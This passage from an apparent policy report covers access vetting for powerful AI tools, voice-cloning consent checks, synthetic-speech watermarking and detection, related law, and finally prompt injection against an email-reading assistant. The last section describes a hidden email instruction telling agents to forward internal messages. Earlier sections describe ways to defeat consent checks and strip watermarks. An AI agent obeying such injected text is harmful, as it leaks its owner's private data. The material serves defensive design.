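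By September 2026 OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That total doesn't show how many of them later misused their access, which we would need to know to judge the vetting. OpenAI's Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, states that the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse.

Monitoring is meant to catch customers whom vetting wrongly admits. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data for this purpose. It is also introducing a system in which companies store the data in their own cloud accounts and, by default, do any human review themselves. That should work well against a rogue employee but would work badly against a malicious company, so the initial vetting matters more under this system.

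Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access, but they can target a withdrawal only as precisely as they can identify their users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Withdrawing access also doesn't remove outputs a customer already has, such as a working exploit or an hour of cloned speech.

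### Who gets left out

Critics object that these programmes favour large, established customers. OpenAI named Cisco, Cloudflare, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks among the early users of Daybreak, though Quartz (2026) also reported that OpenAI's wider cyber programme had extended access to thousands of individual professionals. Claude blocked a writer for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) one morning, and Anthropic approved the writer that afternoon. The writer concluded that approval depends on public work tied to a specific organisation.

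People without such ties can have a harder time getting access. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described applying as an individual. Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher instantly, but OpenAI's system refused access after confirming the researcher's identity. OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. The researcher suspected a bug, and one complaint can't show how common the problem is.

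The written rules are better evidence. Individuals can't apply for the top tiers at either company, however skilled they are. Academic labs can apply for GPT-Rosalind through a dedicated plan only if they are at US universities, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Under an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may also turn down organisations because of the legal environment they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

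Both companies have responded, mostly with money. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, electricity operators, local governments, community banks and other defenders with few resources. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Subsidies can help a small water utility pay for access it qualifies for, but they don't help a freelance tester who doesn't qualify, even if the tester can pay.

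Anthropic's evidence rules accommodate small firms better. A testing company without major accreditations can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Some bias towards established customers is probably unavoidable, since a track record is most of the evidence a provider has. This bias is easier to defend for writing exploits than for everyday defensive work, for which individuals can already get access.

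### The three decisions for the office assistant

Suppose a developer wants to sell the office assistant, with its cloned voice, to small businesses. Reading mail and running Python are worth offering to every customer, because the product would be useless without them and their dangers depend heavily on the form in which they are offered. For example, Python running in an isolated environment with no network connection can still analyse a spreadsheet but can't send it to anyone.

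Sending mail is riskier because it is irreversible and can harm strangers. But mail software is widely available, so withholding the tool would barely inconvenience a criminal. The developer could offer everyone a limited form in which the assistant drafts messages and the owner sends them. Automatic sending could come later, with a low daily limit for new accounts that rises as they build a clean record. A sudden burst of mail to unknown addresses is also fairly easy to detect.

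The developer should treat phone calls in a preset voice and phone calls in a clone of the owner's voice as separate capabilities. An assistant with a preset voice that introduces itself as an AI is enough for chasing an unpaid invoice, so the developer can offer that widely. A cloned voice adds little for most owners, and the person who answers the phone bears the risk. It could matter enormously, though, to an owner who can no longer speak.

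This product would combine a cloned voice with a phone line, an address book and an agent that can keep a conversation going. A fraudster could get a cloned voice elsewhere, but the combination is harder to find. The developer should therefore restrict cloning to owners who pass an identity check, let them copy only their own voice, and limit calls to people they already deal with. It should also be ready to cut off an account the day it receives a credible complaint, though that would be too late for the first victim.

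## Consent checks before a voice is cloned

The developer of the office assistant wants each owner to clone only their own voice. An identity check alone can't ensure this, because an owner with a genuine passport can still upload a recording of someone else. The developer also needs to check that the recorded voice is the owner's.

### How a model copies a voice

A speech synthesiser needs the words to speak and a representation of a voice. For a preset voice, the provider prepares that representation in advance, as OpenAI did with its professional actors. For a cloned voice, it comes from a recording the user supplies.

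The fastest kind of cloning leaves the model unchanged. Fora Soft, a software company, explains that ElevenLabs' Instant Voice Clone uses the recording as a reference and imitates it when it generates speech. About 30 seconds of clear audio can be enough, and the clone is ready in seconds. Background noise in the sample carries over to the clone, which also reproduces emotions less well if the speaker didn't show them in the sample.

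The company's Professional Voice Clone fine-tunes the model, adjusting its internal settings to the speaker, using about 30 minutes of high-quality audio. This takes longer but captures the voice more fully. A fraudster who only has to get through a short phone call on a poor line may not need that quality, and many people have already posted 30 seconds of clear speech online.

A designed voice needs no recording. The user describes a voice, such as a calm adult one with a mid-range pitch and an American accent, and the model generates it. OpenAI offers this to all its API customers without requiring a consent recording, because there is no speaker to ask. It forbids children's voices and any request to imitate a named person, public figure or fictional character.

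Users can partly evade the ban on named people simply by describing a politician's accent, age, rasp and pace. But a written description contains far less information about a voice than a recording does, so the result is much less likely to fool someone who knows the speaker. It is therefore reasonable to offer voices designed from descriptions widely and restrict clones.

### OpenAI's procedure

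OpenAI offers cloning only to eligible customers, with a limit of 20 recorded voices per organisation. In autumn 2026 its documented procedure for them had four steps:

1. The speaker reads a set consent sentence aloud. OpenAI provides it in 16 languages, and any departure from the wording makes the request fail.
2. The speaker makes a separate sample recording of at most 60 seconds, which the model will imitate.
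3. The customer uploads both recordings, and OpenAI's system rejects the request if the speakers don't match.
4. The customer receives an identifier for the new voice.

A consent check needs both the consent sentence and the speaker match. If only a voice sample were required, a fraudster could upload a clip from a colleague's podcast. Adding the sentence without the match would still let him read it himself and submit the podcast clip as the sample. When both are required, he needs a recording of the colleague saying that she owns the voice and agrees to its use for a synthetic model, which few people have ever said in public.

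The consent sentence is public and never changes, so a fraudster can clone the colleague's voice with a less careful service, have the clone read the sentence, and upload the result as a file. OpenAI's guide describes no test for synthetic speech at this step. Much of the protection therefore comes from the restriction to eligible customers, because the fraudster would first need access to an organisation that OpenAI had approved.

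### How other companies check consent

Google began offering cloning with its Gemini 3.8 Flash speech model on 23 September 2026. The user supplies a 30-second sample and a spoken consent recording from the voice's owner, and the system checks that the two match (Constantin, 2026, *Google’s new Gemini TTS models can clone a voice from 30 seconds*). This is close to OpenAI's procedure, but Google put it in a developer product and restricted it by location. Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) lists Illinois, Texas, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and India as excluded from cloning through Google AI Studio. Developers in France can still design voices from a description. Google gave no reason for the exclusions.

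ElevenLabs has two levels of consent check. For an instant clone, available from $6 a month, the user confirms that they have the right to clone the voice. For a professional clone, the user must record themselves reading on-screen text within a time limit, and the system compares the recording with the uploaded samples. ElevenLabs allows professional clones only of the account holder's own voice, so a narrator who wants a client to use her voice has to create the clone on her own account and share it.

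The stronger check therefore applies to the slower product, while the one that can clone a voice from a short clip requires only a ticked box. ElevenLabs' *Safety* lists a safeguard that partly makes up for this, a system that blocks attempts to clone celebrities and other high-risk voices. It would protect a president, but not private individuals such as a payroll manager or somebody's grandson.

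Speechify's API used to accept a name and email address as proof of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement. The company issues a single-use phrase that soon expires, the speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify checks the words against the phrase and the voice against the sample. Because the phrase is new each time, a recording that a fraudster prepared earlier won't contain it.

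Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposed a similar gate, with working code, about a year earlier. A language model writes a new pair of sentences for each request. The first gives consent and names the cloning model, and the second covers a range of vowels and consonants. In the demonstration, cloning starts only once speech recognition confirms that the speaker has read the text, and the cloning model copies the voice from that recording. This removes the need for a speaker match, because there is no second recording that could belong to someone else.

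Hugging Face also recommends accepting audio only from a live microphone, and acknowledges that its gate isn't foolproof. Someone could still produce the required sentence with another speech synthesiser.

### Speaker verification and its errors

Speaker verification tests whether two recordings come from the same voice. In a common method, a neural network converts each recording into a list of numbers, trained so that recordings of one person give similar lists. Software then calculates a similarity score, often

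$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two lists. The score is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. The provider picks a threshold and accepts any pair that scores above it.

No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. One person sounds different with a cold or on another microphone, and siblings can sound alike. Human listeners have the same trouble. Those in Tang and Groh's study often failed to match two genuine recordings of one speaker.

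A higher threshold reduces false acceptances, which let impostors through, but increases false rejections, which block genuine speakers.

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 cloning requests, each with a recording of a consent sentence and a sample of the voice to be cloned. In 98,000 of them, the same person made both recordings. In 1,600, an impostor read the consent sentence in his own voice and attached a sample of someone else's. In the other 400, an impostor used another service to generate the sentence in the victim's voice. All the numbers here, including the error rates in the table, are invented for illustration.

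| Type of error | Requests at risk | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection of a genuine speaker | 98,000 | 980 (1%) | 5,880 (6%) |
| False acceptance of an impostor's own voice | 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| False acceptance of a cloned voice | 400 | 280 (70%) | 200 (50%) |

Raising the threshold stops 152 more impostors but turns away 4,900 more genuine speakers, or about 32 for each additional impostor stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a rejection is for a genuine speaker. If the speaker can record again in a quieter room, they lose only a minute, and the higher threshold is easy to justify.

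Impostors can try again too. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an impostor who made ten attempts would get through about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the same two voices tend to get similar scores each time, but a provider should still limit how often an account can fail the check.

At the higher threshold, 200 of the 208 successful impostors used a clone. A stricter speaker match does little to stop them, because a good clone has the features the match measures. The real proportions could be very different. OpenAI's guide and Speechify's migration guide give neither a threshold nor an error rate, so a customer can't tell from them how well either check works.

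### Four things a check might establish

A provider that says it verifies consent could mean that the two voices match, that a live person spoke, that this person agreed, or that the agreement covers the intended use. Confirming one of these does not establish the next.

| Procedure | Voices match | Live person | Agreement | Use covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, recorded voices | Automatic comparison | No documented test | Set sentence | Creation of a voice model |
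| Google, Gemini 3.8 | Automatic comparison | No reported test | Spoken consent | Not reported |
| ElevenLabs, instant | No consent recording to compare | No test | User's word | User's word |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Automatic comparison | Timed reading | Implied by the reading | Clone on the speaker's own account |
| Speechify's API | Automatic comparison | New phrase with a short life | Phrase read aloud | Cloning in one customer's workspace |
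| Hugging Face's demonstration | Same recording for both | New sentence; live microphone advised | Spoken consent | Speech from a named model |

Evidence of a live speaker is weaker than the table may suggest. Asking for a new phrase defeats old recordings, but an instant clone is ready in seconds and can read any phrase. Requiring a live microphone doesn't solve the problem either, because it will pick up whatever a loudspeaker plays. An impostor could also answer a live prompt using software that changes their voice to the victim's as they talk. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised real-time cloning in a letter to ElevenLabs' co-founder Mati Staniszewski, citing researchers who found it within reach of people with limited technical skill.

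The scope of the agreement gets the least attention. The sentence that OpenAI has speakers read permits OpenAI to create a voice model, but mentions neither the customer nor what the voice will be used to say. An actor would read the same words whether they had agreed to narrate a safety video or to have their voice used in thousands of sales calls. Microsoft goes further with its personal voice feature by requiring the speaker to acknowledge that the customer will create and use the voice, which identifies who will use it but not for what purpose.

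A customer may be unable to narrow the consent within the provider's procedure. Google Cloud's documentation for a separate cloning service, *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice*, requires a standard consent script and doesn't let customers substitute their own. A developer who wants a narrower agreement has to put it in a contract and enforce it with other controls. For example, the office assistant's owner might agree to a clone that chases unpaid invoices, but nothing in the consent recording would stop the assistant from using the clone to phone the bank.

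### What independent tests found

In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Only Descript and Resemble AI required more than a ticked box. NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI made users record audio in real time, but that the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a specific spoken statement, which was hard to fake without a clone from another service.

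This check covered only six companies and looked at whether safeguards existed, so it produced no error rates. It did show that services with weak checks undermine those with strong ones, because anyone stopped by Descript's required statement could have generated that statement with one of the four services that only had a box to tick.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, reported tests of Speechify Studio, a voiceover product. Studio displayed a script for the speaker to read, but accepted a pre-recorded clip with different words. It then asked the user to enter a name and tick a box. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a fake Biden call that voters received before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The complaint argues against Speechify and its allegations have not been tested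 in court, but these tests were simple and their results are easy to interpret.

Speechify ended its old API procedure two months later. It gave customers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered cloning without a consent check "a safety liability". This is the clearest improvement since the 2025 assessment. However, the announcement covers the API, while the complaint was about Studio. Existing clones also keep working, including any that users made without the speaker's agreement.

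ElevenLabs has changed less on this point. In November 2026, Fora Soft still described the consent check for an instant clone as a checkbox that the user ticks.

### Hard cases

**A coerced speaker.** Suppose a manager tells an employee to record the consent sentence or lose her job. She is speaking live, her voice matches, and she says the right words, so every procedure in the table accepts her. Explicit wording helps more against trickery than against threats. One commenter on Hugging Face's post noted that a stranger can ask someone to say a few words for a ringtone, but would find it much harder to slip in a sentence about consenting to cloning.

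Protection against coercion has to come later, when the speaker is away from whoever is coercing her. A provider could then contact her privately and let her withdraw her consent. Speechify's old consent record included an email address for the speaker, but its new one does not. The customer supplied that address, so it proved nothing, but it gave the company a way to try to contact the speaker. OpenAI's guide mentions revoked voices but doesn't explain how a speaker who isn't the customer could have one revoked.

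Some consent checks require the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, which a dead person can't do. A widow who wants a clone of her husband's voice to read to their grandchildren can't pass these checks. ElevenLabs' instant clone requires only her word that she has the right to make it, but a stranger could give the same assurance. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how the widow of Phil Sayer, who recorded the "Mind the Gap" announcement, found a clone of his voice on a consumer platform. His family had not agreed to it.

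A voice match would not have settled that case, since the clone presumably did sound like Sayer. The provider would need to know who can decide for him, and finding out would take documents and perhaps a lawyer. People who want their families to have a clone can avoid some of this difficulty by recording their consent while they are alive, including who may use the voice and for what.

Most politicians won't agree to let a satirist clone their voices, so a consent requirement blocks parody as well as fake calls to voters. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Impersonation of Real Individuals* summarises ElevenLabs' rule as a ban on imitating a real person to deceive, which an obvious joke doesn't do. But the company's software acts before anyone has written the joke, so it blocks cloning based on whose voice it is rather than what the clone is for.

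A satirist who can't clone a politician's voice can still hire an impressionist. If the impressionist reads both the consent sentence and the sample in the imitated voice, the recordings will match, and the speaker will have consented. A list of protected voices might catch the imitation, but that would also block the satire. For a general cloning service, blocking clones of politicians' voices is probably the right default, because satirists can hire impressionists and a convincing fake can spread before anyone corrects it.

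Patients who have lost their voice have the strongest claim to a clone but may be unable to pass any of the spoken checks. Old recordings can supply the sample, as a school video did for the young patient in OpenAI's early trial, but they won't contain the consent sentence. Patients who can still speak with difficulty may also fail, if the system transcribes their words wrongly or their voice no longer matches recordings from before the illness. False rejections would then most affect people who can't fix the problem by recording again.

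ElevenLabs' checkbox would let this patient through, but also anyone else who had found the same recordings. A better exception would let the patient consent in writing or with an eye-tracking device, and require a clinician to confirm the patient's identity and the source of the recordings. The provider would have to contact the clinic using details it had found independently, because a fraudster could invent both the patient and the doctor.

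## Marking, detecting and regulating synthetic speech

A consent check can do nothing about a cloned recording that already exists. Suppose someone posts a clip of a company director admitting to fraud, and she insists she never said it. Reporters, the platform and the police then need to find out where the sound came from. Four things could help them:

- A watermark is a faint signal that the provider of a speech synthesiser hides in the sound itself.
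- Provenance metadata is a record attached to the audio file, stating which tool made it.
- A detector is a classifier that guesses from the sound whether a machine produced it.
- Disclosure means telling listeners, in words or with a label, that the speech is artificial.

Watermarks and metadata depend on the provider's cooperation, and disclosure depends on whoever publishes the clip. Detectors are the only one of these methods that can work when someone is hiding the speech's origin.

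Metadata is the easiest kind of marking to lose. Many companies use C2PA, a shared standard for digitally signed records of a file's origin. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but anyone can delete the record entirely. OpenAI points out that uploading, downloading or converting a file can also remove it by accident. A phone call has no file to carry a record, so identifying much synthetic speech depends mainly on the watermark.

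### How a watermark is added and read

A common design uses two neural networks, one to add the mark and one to read it:

1. The synthesiser produces a clip.
2. The first network takes the clip and a short message, such as a number identifying the provider, and computes a faint pattern that encodes the message.
3. Software adds this pattern to the sound wave. ElevenLabs' *Audio Detector* explains that SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, sits at frequencies where the existing audio masks it from the human ear.
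4. When someone later submits a suspect clip, the second network scores each short stretch of it for the pattern.
5. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a mark and decodes the message.

Engineers train the network that adds the watermark together with the network that reads it. Between the two steps, they damage the clip with noise, cuts or compression so that the networks learn patterns that survive. Some watermarks carry no message and can only be detected as present or absent, which is enough to label a clip but not to trace it to an account.

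Other watermarks enter while the model is generating speech. Many speech models build sound from tokens, which are numbered fragments chosen one after another from a list of likely candidates. In a simplified scheme, a secret key divides the tokens into two halves, green and red, and the model slightly favours green. The reader converts the clip back into tokens and counts the green ones. If it finds $g$ green tokens out of $n$, the probability of finding at least that many in unmarked speech is

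$$p = \sum_{k=g}^{n} \binom{n}{k} 2^{-n}$$

In 200 tokens of unmarked speech, about 100 should be green. The probability $p$ of finding 140 or more by chance is below one in 100 million, so the detector can report a mark with confidence. If it reports a mark whenever $p$ is below 1%, it will wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked clips.

Converting sound back into tokens doesn't always recover the original ones, and compression makes this worse. If these errors reduced the green count from 140 to 112, $p$ would rise to about 5% and the detector would miss the watermark.

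The choice of watermarking method can determine whether a watermark is detected. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) compared two methods on the speech model CosyVoice3. The baseline gave a $p$-value of about 0.034, too high to pass a 1% threshold, while the paper's own method gave about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. On another model, Spark-TTS, both methods passed easily.

### What a watermark survives

ElevenLabs began adding SynthID watermarks to its audio in June 2026. Fletcher, writing for the company in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, says the watermark remains after someone trims a clip, speeds it up or converts it to another file type. He reports a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate but gives no figures for either.

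Researchers have started to test watermarks in more comparable ways. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) subjected watermarked clips to thirteen alterations, including echo, added noise and MP3 compression, and measured how many watermarks the detector still found at a 1% false-positive rate. Without a fixed rate, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every clip. Most of the alterations came from an existing benchmark, AudioMarkBench, and the paper's method beat its closest rivals on them.

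Audio watermarks are harder to preserve through neural codecs than through MP3 compression. A neural codec compresses speech into a compact code and then generates new sound from it. The result sounds much the same, but the codec isn't designed to preserve patterns nobody can hear. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) note in *CRAW* that existing watermarks added after synthesis fail under neural codecs and under denoisers, which remove background noise. Ordinary storage and transmission use both, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

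Training speech watermarks against audio codecs helps them survive compression. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that watermarks trained with two codecs, Mimi and SNAC, showed promising robustness to codecs not used in training. The choice of training codec made a significant difference, so a provider can't assume that a watermark trained against one codec will survive others.

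An attacker can also try to remove a watermark by running the clip through a second voice model. *SoK* (2025) tested this on seven watermarking schemes, using both text-to-speech and voice conversion, which changes one voice into another. Voice conversion consistently preserved audio quality better, which makes it the more attractive method for attackers.

A traditional phone call discards most sound above about 3,400 hertz, compresses the rest, and can add dropouts and background noise. Laboratory tests of filtering and compression reproduce only part of this damage, so a developer whose product makes phone calls should test its watermark on real calls.

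Even a mark that survives the call may not help the person who answers, because they can't upload a live conversation to a website before deciding whether to trust the caller. Their phone or network would have to detect the mark during the call, or someone would have to record the call and check it afterwards.

### Detectors that need no watermark

ElevenLabs offers a speech classifier as well as a watermark reader. A classifier learns from examples of real and synthetic speech, then looks for similar traces in new clips. Unlike a watermark reader, it can examine speech from a provider that adds no mark, but it may do badly on speech from a synthesiser unlike those it learned from.

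False alarms are a serious problem when most speech is genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a synthetic voice, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector will flag 90 synthetic calls and 999 genuine ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be right. The bank would therefore do better to ask flagged callers an extra security question than to block them.

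### Whether listeners can tell

People are unreliable detectors too. In an earlier large experiment with English and Mandarin speech, listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, compared with the 61% that Barrington and colleagues found. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), which reports the experiment.

Synthetic speech may be even harder to detect in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people each judged 16 clips of scam audio. They were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16. The sample is too small to show that people are worse than chance, and a few misleading clips could account for the shortfall. The more useful finding is that participants relied on emotion and other features of delivery, which synthesisers increasingly reproduce.

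A clone also has to sound like a particular person. Tang and Groh played listeners a recording of a person alongside a voice clone. Listeners judged the two to be the same speaker 59% of the time when the clone was of the person recorded and 27% of the time when it was of someone else, so the clones were reproducing something specific to the speaker.

Relatives and friends might do better than the strangers in these experiments. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also used unfamiliar voices, suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker's voice well.

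In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but didn't make them better at identifying it. Longer training might work, but until someone shows that it does, hanging up and calling back on a known number is much safer than trying to judge the voice.

### What a missing mark means

A watermark can identify synthetic speech only if the provider adds one. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* states that none of the company's audio from before June 2026 is watermarked. People who use open-weight models can often turn off the watermarking code.

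Anyone checking for a mark also has to know which one to look for. OpenAI's public checker finds only signals associated with its own tools. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a wider checker that covers Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. A reporter who finds nothing with one checker has not ruled out marks that only another can detect.

How much a missing mark reveals depends on how many synthetic clips carry a readable one. Call that share $m$, and suppose a reporter initially thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or synthetic. After a check finds no mark, the probability that it is synthetic is

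$$\frac{1-m}{2-m}$$

If $m$ is 90%, the probability falls from 50% to about 9%, but if $m$ is 10%, it falls only to 47%. For a suspected fraud, $m$ should be measured among clips made to deceive. It could stay low there even if nearly all honest synthetic speech were marked, because people who make deceptive clips can choose a service that adds no mark or try to remove it. The absence of a mark is therefore almost no evidence that a suspect clip is genuine.

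Free public checkers make this slightly worse, because an offender can keep altering a clip until the checker no longer finds the mark. But if only providers could read marks, reporters and victims would have to trust a company's result.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, which is the best reply to the objection. ElevenLabs gives each file its own pattern and says its systems can trace audio back to the user who generated it. The company can then ban that user, find out how the clone passed its consent check, and fix the weakness. Stolen accounts limit tracing, as they limit identity checks, but it still makes a marked service a worse choice for a criminal.

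A mark doesn't prove deception, though, because the director's own staff might have made the clip with a clone she approved. The mark also has to be hard to forge, or someone could discredit a genuine recording by adding one. ElevenLabs says nobody can copy its mark onto audio it did not generate.

### The law in December 2026

Some laws protect the listener, and others protect the person whose voice is copied. The laws also put different duties on the company that makes the tool and on the person or business that uses it.

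| Law | What the toolmaker must do | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it; design voice agents so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | Disclose that a deepfake is artificial |
| EU ban on non-consensual intimate material | Not sell systems intended to make it, or systems that foreseeably produce it without reasonable safeguards | Not use AI to make it |
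| French penal code, Article 226-8 | No specific duty | Not spread AI-generated words of an identifiable person without consent, unless the artificial origin is evident or disclosed |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | No specific duty, unless it also places the calls | Get the called person's prior consent, with some exceptions |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Not distribute tools whose main purpose is to produce people's voices without authorisation | Not knowingly publish an unauthorised voice or imitation |
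| California's AB 2602 | No specific duty | Describe the intended uses of a performer's digital replica in the contract |

The EU's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave synthesisers already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, an extension that has now expired. The ban on systems for making non-consensual intimate material took effect the same day, and the regulation's reasons for it explicitly mention audio.

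A voluntary EU code explains how to meet the marking and labelling duties. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), providers should normally use both signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. They should also offer a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge, and make watermark detection work across providers by 2 February 2027. Audio-only deepfakes need a spoken disclaimer at the start. The fine for breaking the underlying law can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

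According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers by 18 November 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Resemble AI, but not ElevenLabs. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show regulators that its own measures are adequate. Although OpenAI signed, its help page lists only a watermark for audio, while it lists both metadata and a watermark for images. One possible reason is that live speech has no file to carry metadata.

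For the office assistant, the owner's consent to a clone would not remove the duty to tell the person who answers that the voice is synthetic, because disclosure protects the listener. The EU defines a deepfake by whether it resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic, so a clone made with permission can still be a deepfake.

US law on calls focuses on whether the caller has permission. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts the use of an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile and home numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that this includes voices generated by AI. Callers must also identify who is responsible for the call, but the ruling doesn't require them to say that the voice is artificial. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial courts need not follow the FCC's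 reading of the act. A defendant could therefore still argue that a cloned voice isn't artificial, though the wording of the act makes that argument hard to win.

American rights over a person's voice come mainly from state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is unusual in covering toolmakers, but the maker of a general-purpose synthesiser can argue that unauthorised cloning isn't the tool's main purpose. California's law addresses the scope of consent, which the recorded consent sentences mostly don't specify. Since January 2025, a contract term that lets a digital replica replace a performer's own work can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. This protection doesn't apply if a lawyer or union represented the performer in the deal.

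## When text the model reads takes over its tools

Consent checks and disclosure rules protect the people whose voices the office assistant copies and the people it calls. The assistant's owner needs protection too, because a stranger can take control of the assistant just by sending an email that contains a prompt injection.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. The attacker can send a thousand inboxes the same email, with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages, and every agent that summarises the email is at risk.

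### Why a model obeys the wrong person

An application gives the model a single sequence of text. For the office assistant, this includes the developer's instructions, the owner's request, the descriptions of the tools, and the emails. Markers show where each part starts, and developers train models to give the parts different weight, but no software enforces this weighting. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models therefore can't reliably judge an instruction by its source.

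Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a command can get the database to run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and it would be hard to add because the material people give them is full of instructions they need to take into account, such as a supplier's payment terms that a user wants explained.

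Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and having authority over it. The assistant may get Alice's address from the company directory and figures for her summary from the contract, but neither source authorizes it to send the contract to anyone else. An agent has to apply this distinction each time it reads something, because it chooses its next step based on text that mixes instructions with outside material.

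This is a case of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority to carry out a request for someone who lacks that authority. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones. An app without permission to see the phone's location gets it through the system settings app, which does have permission. The office assistant is in the same position as the settings app, because it can read and send the owner's mail, and a stranger without that access gets the assistant to use it for them.

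The usual remedy is for the deputy to check who made each request and use only that person's permissions. This works when requests arrive separately and each has an identified sender. But an injected instruction arrives inside a document that the owner asked the assistant to read, so if the model acts on it, the resulting tool call looks like any other call made for the owner. Agents can also confuse one another, and Ji and colleagues include attacks in which one agent sends instructions to another that has more access.

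### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A fooled model can do only what its tools allow. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The office assistant has all three. Its inbox alone supplies the first two, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it.

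Sometimes a single tool is enough to let an attacker steal private data. Willison describes an MCP connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that an attacker could see. Companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the way data could leave. But when users connect tools from several sources themselves, no company is responsible for checking the combination.

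Removing any one of the three stops the theft, at very different costs to the office assistant's owner.

Without access to private data, the assistant could handle a public enquiries inbox and answer questions about prices and opening hours. It couldn't summarise the supplier contract or check what the owner promised a customer last month, and tasks like these are most of the reason for having it. A stranger could still trick it into sending rude or false replies, but those replies would contain no private data.

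If the assistant couldn't read untrusted text, it could work only on files the owner wrote, so it couldn't summarize the inbox. Letting it read mail from known contacts restores some of the usefulness and some of the risk, because a colleague may forward a stranger's message or a criminal may take over a supplier's account. Even the contract counts as untrusted, because the supplier wrote part of it.

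Without a way to send data out, the assistant could read everything and draft replies for the owner to send. The owner would lose only automatic sending and phone calls, which for most owners is the smallest loss of the three. Blocking every way out is harder than it looks. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link can leak data, because the web address can contain the stolen text. The developer therefore has to remove the email tool, block remote images in drafts, and cut off the Python environment's network connection. The owner also has to read each draft before sending it.

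Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes. It covers an injected email that gets the assistant to delete the owner's files, which Willison's test doesn't cover because no data is stolen.

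An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, a stranger's message could lead an agent to cancel a restaurant's bookings even if the agent has no access to private data. Applying the rule only within a single session also leaves a gap if the agent keeps notes between sessions, because text from a stranger's email on Monday can influence what it does with private files on Tuesday. Many people also want an assistant that combines all the properties, so a strict rule may push them towards a less careful product.

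A developer might also reply that the rule is out of date if current models resist nearly every attack.

### How often attacks succeed

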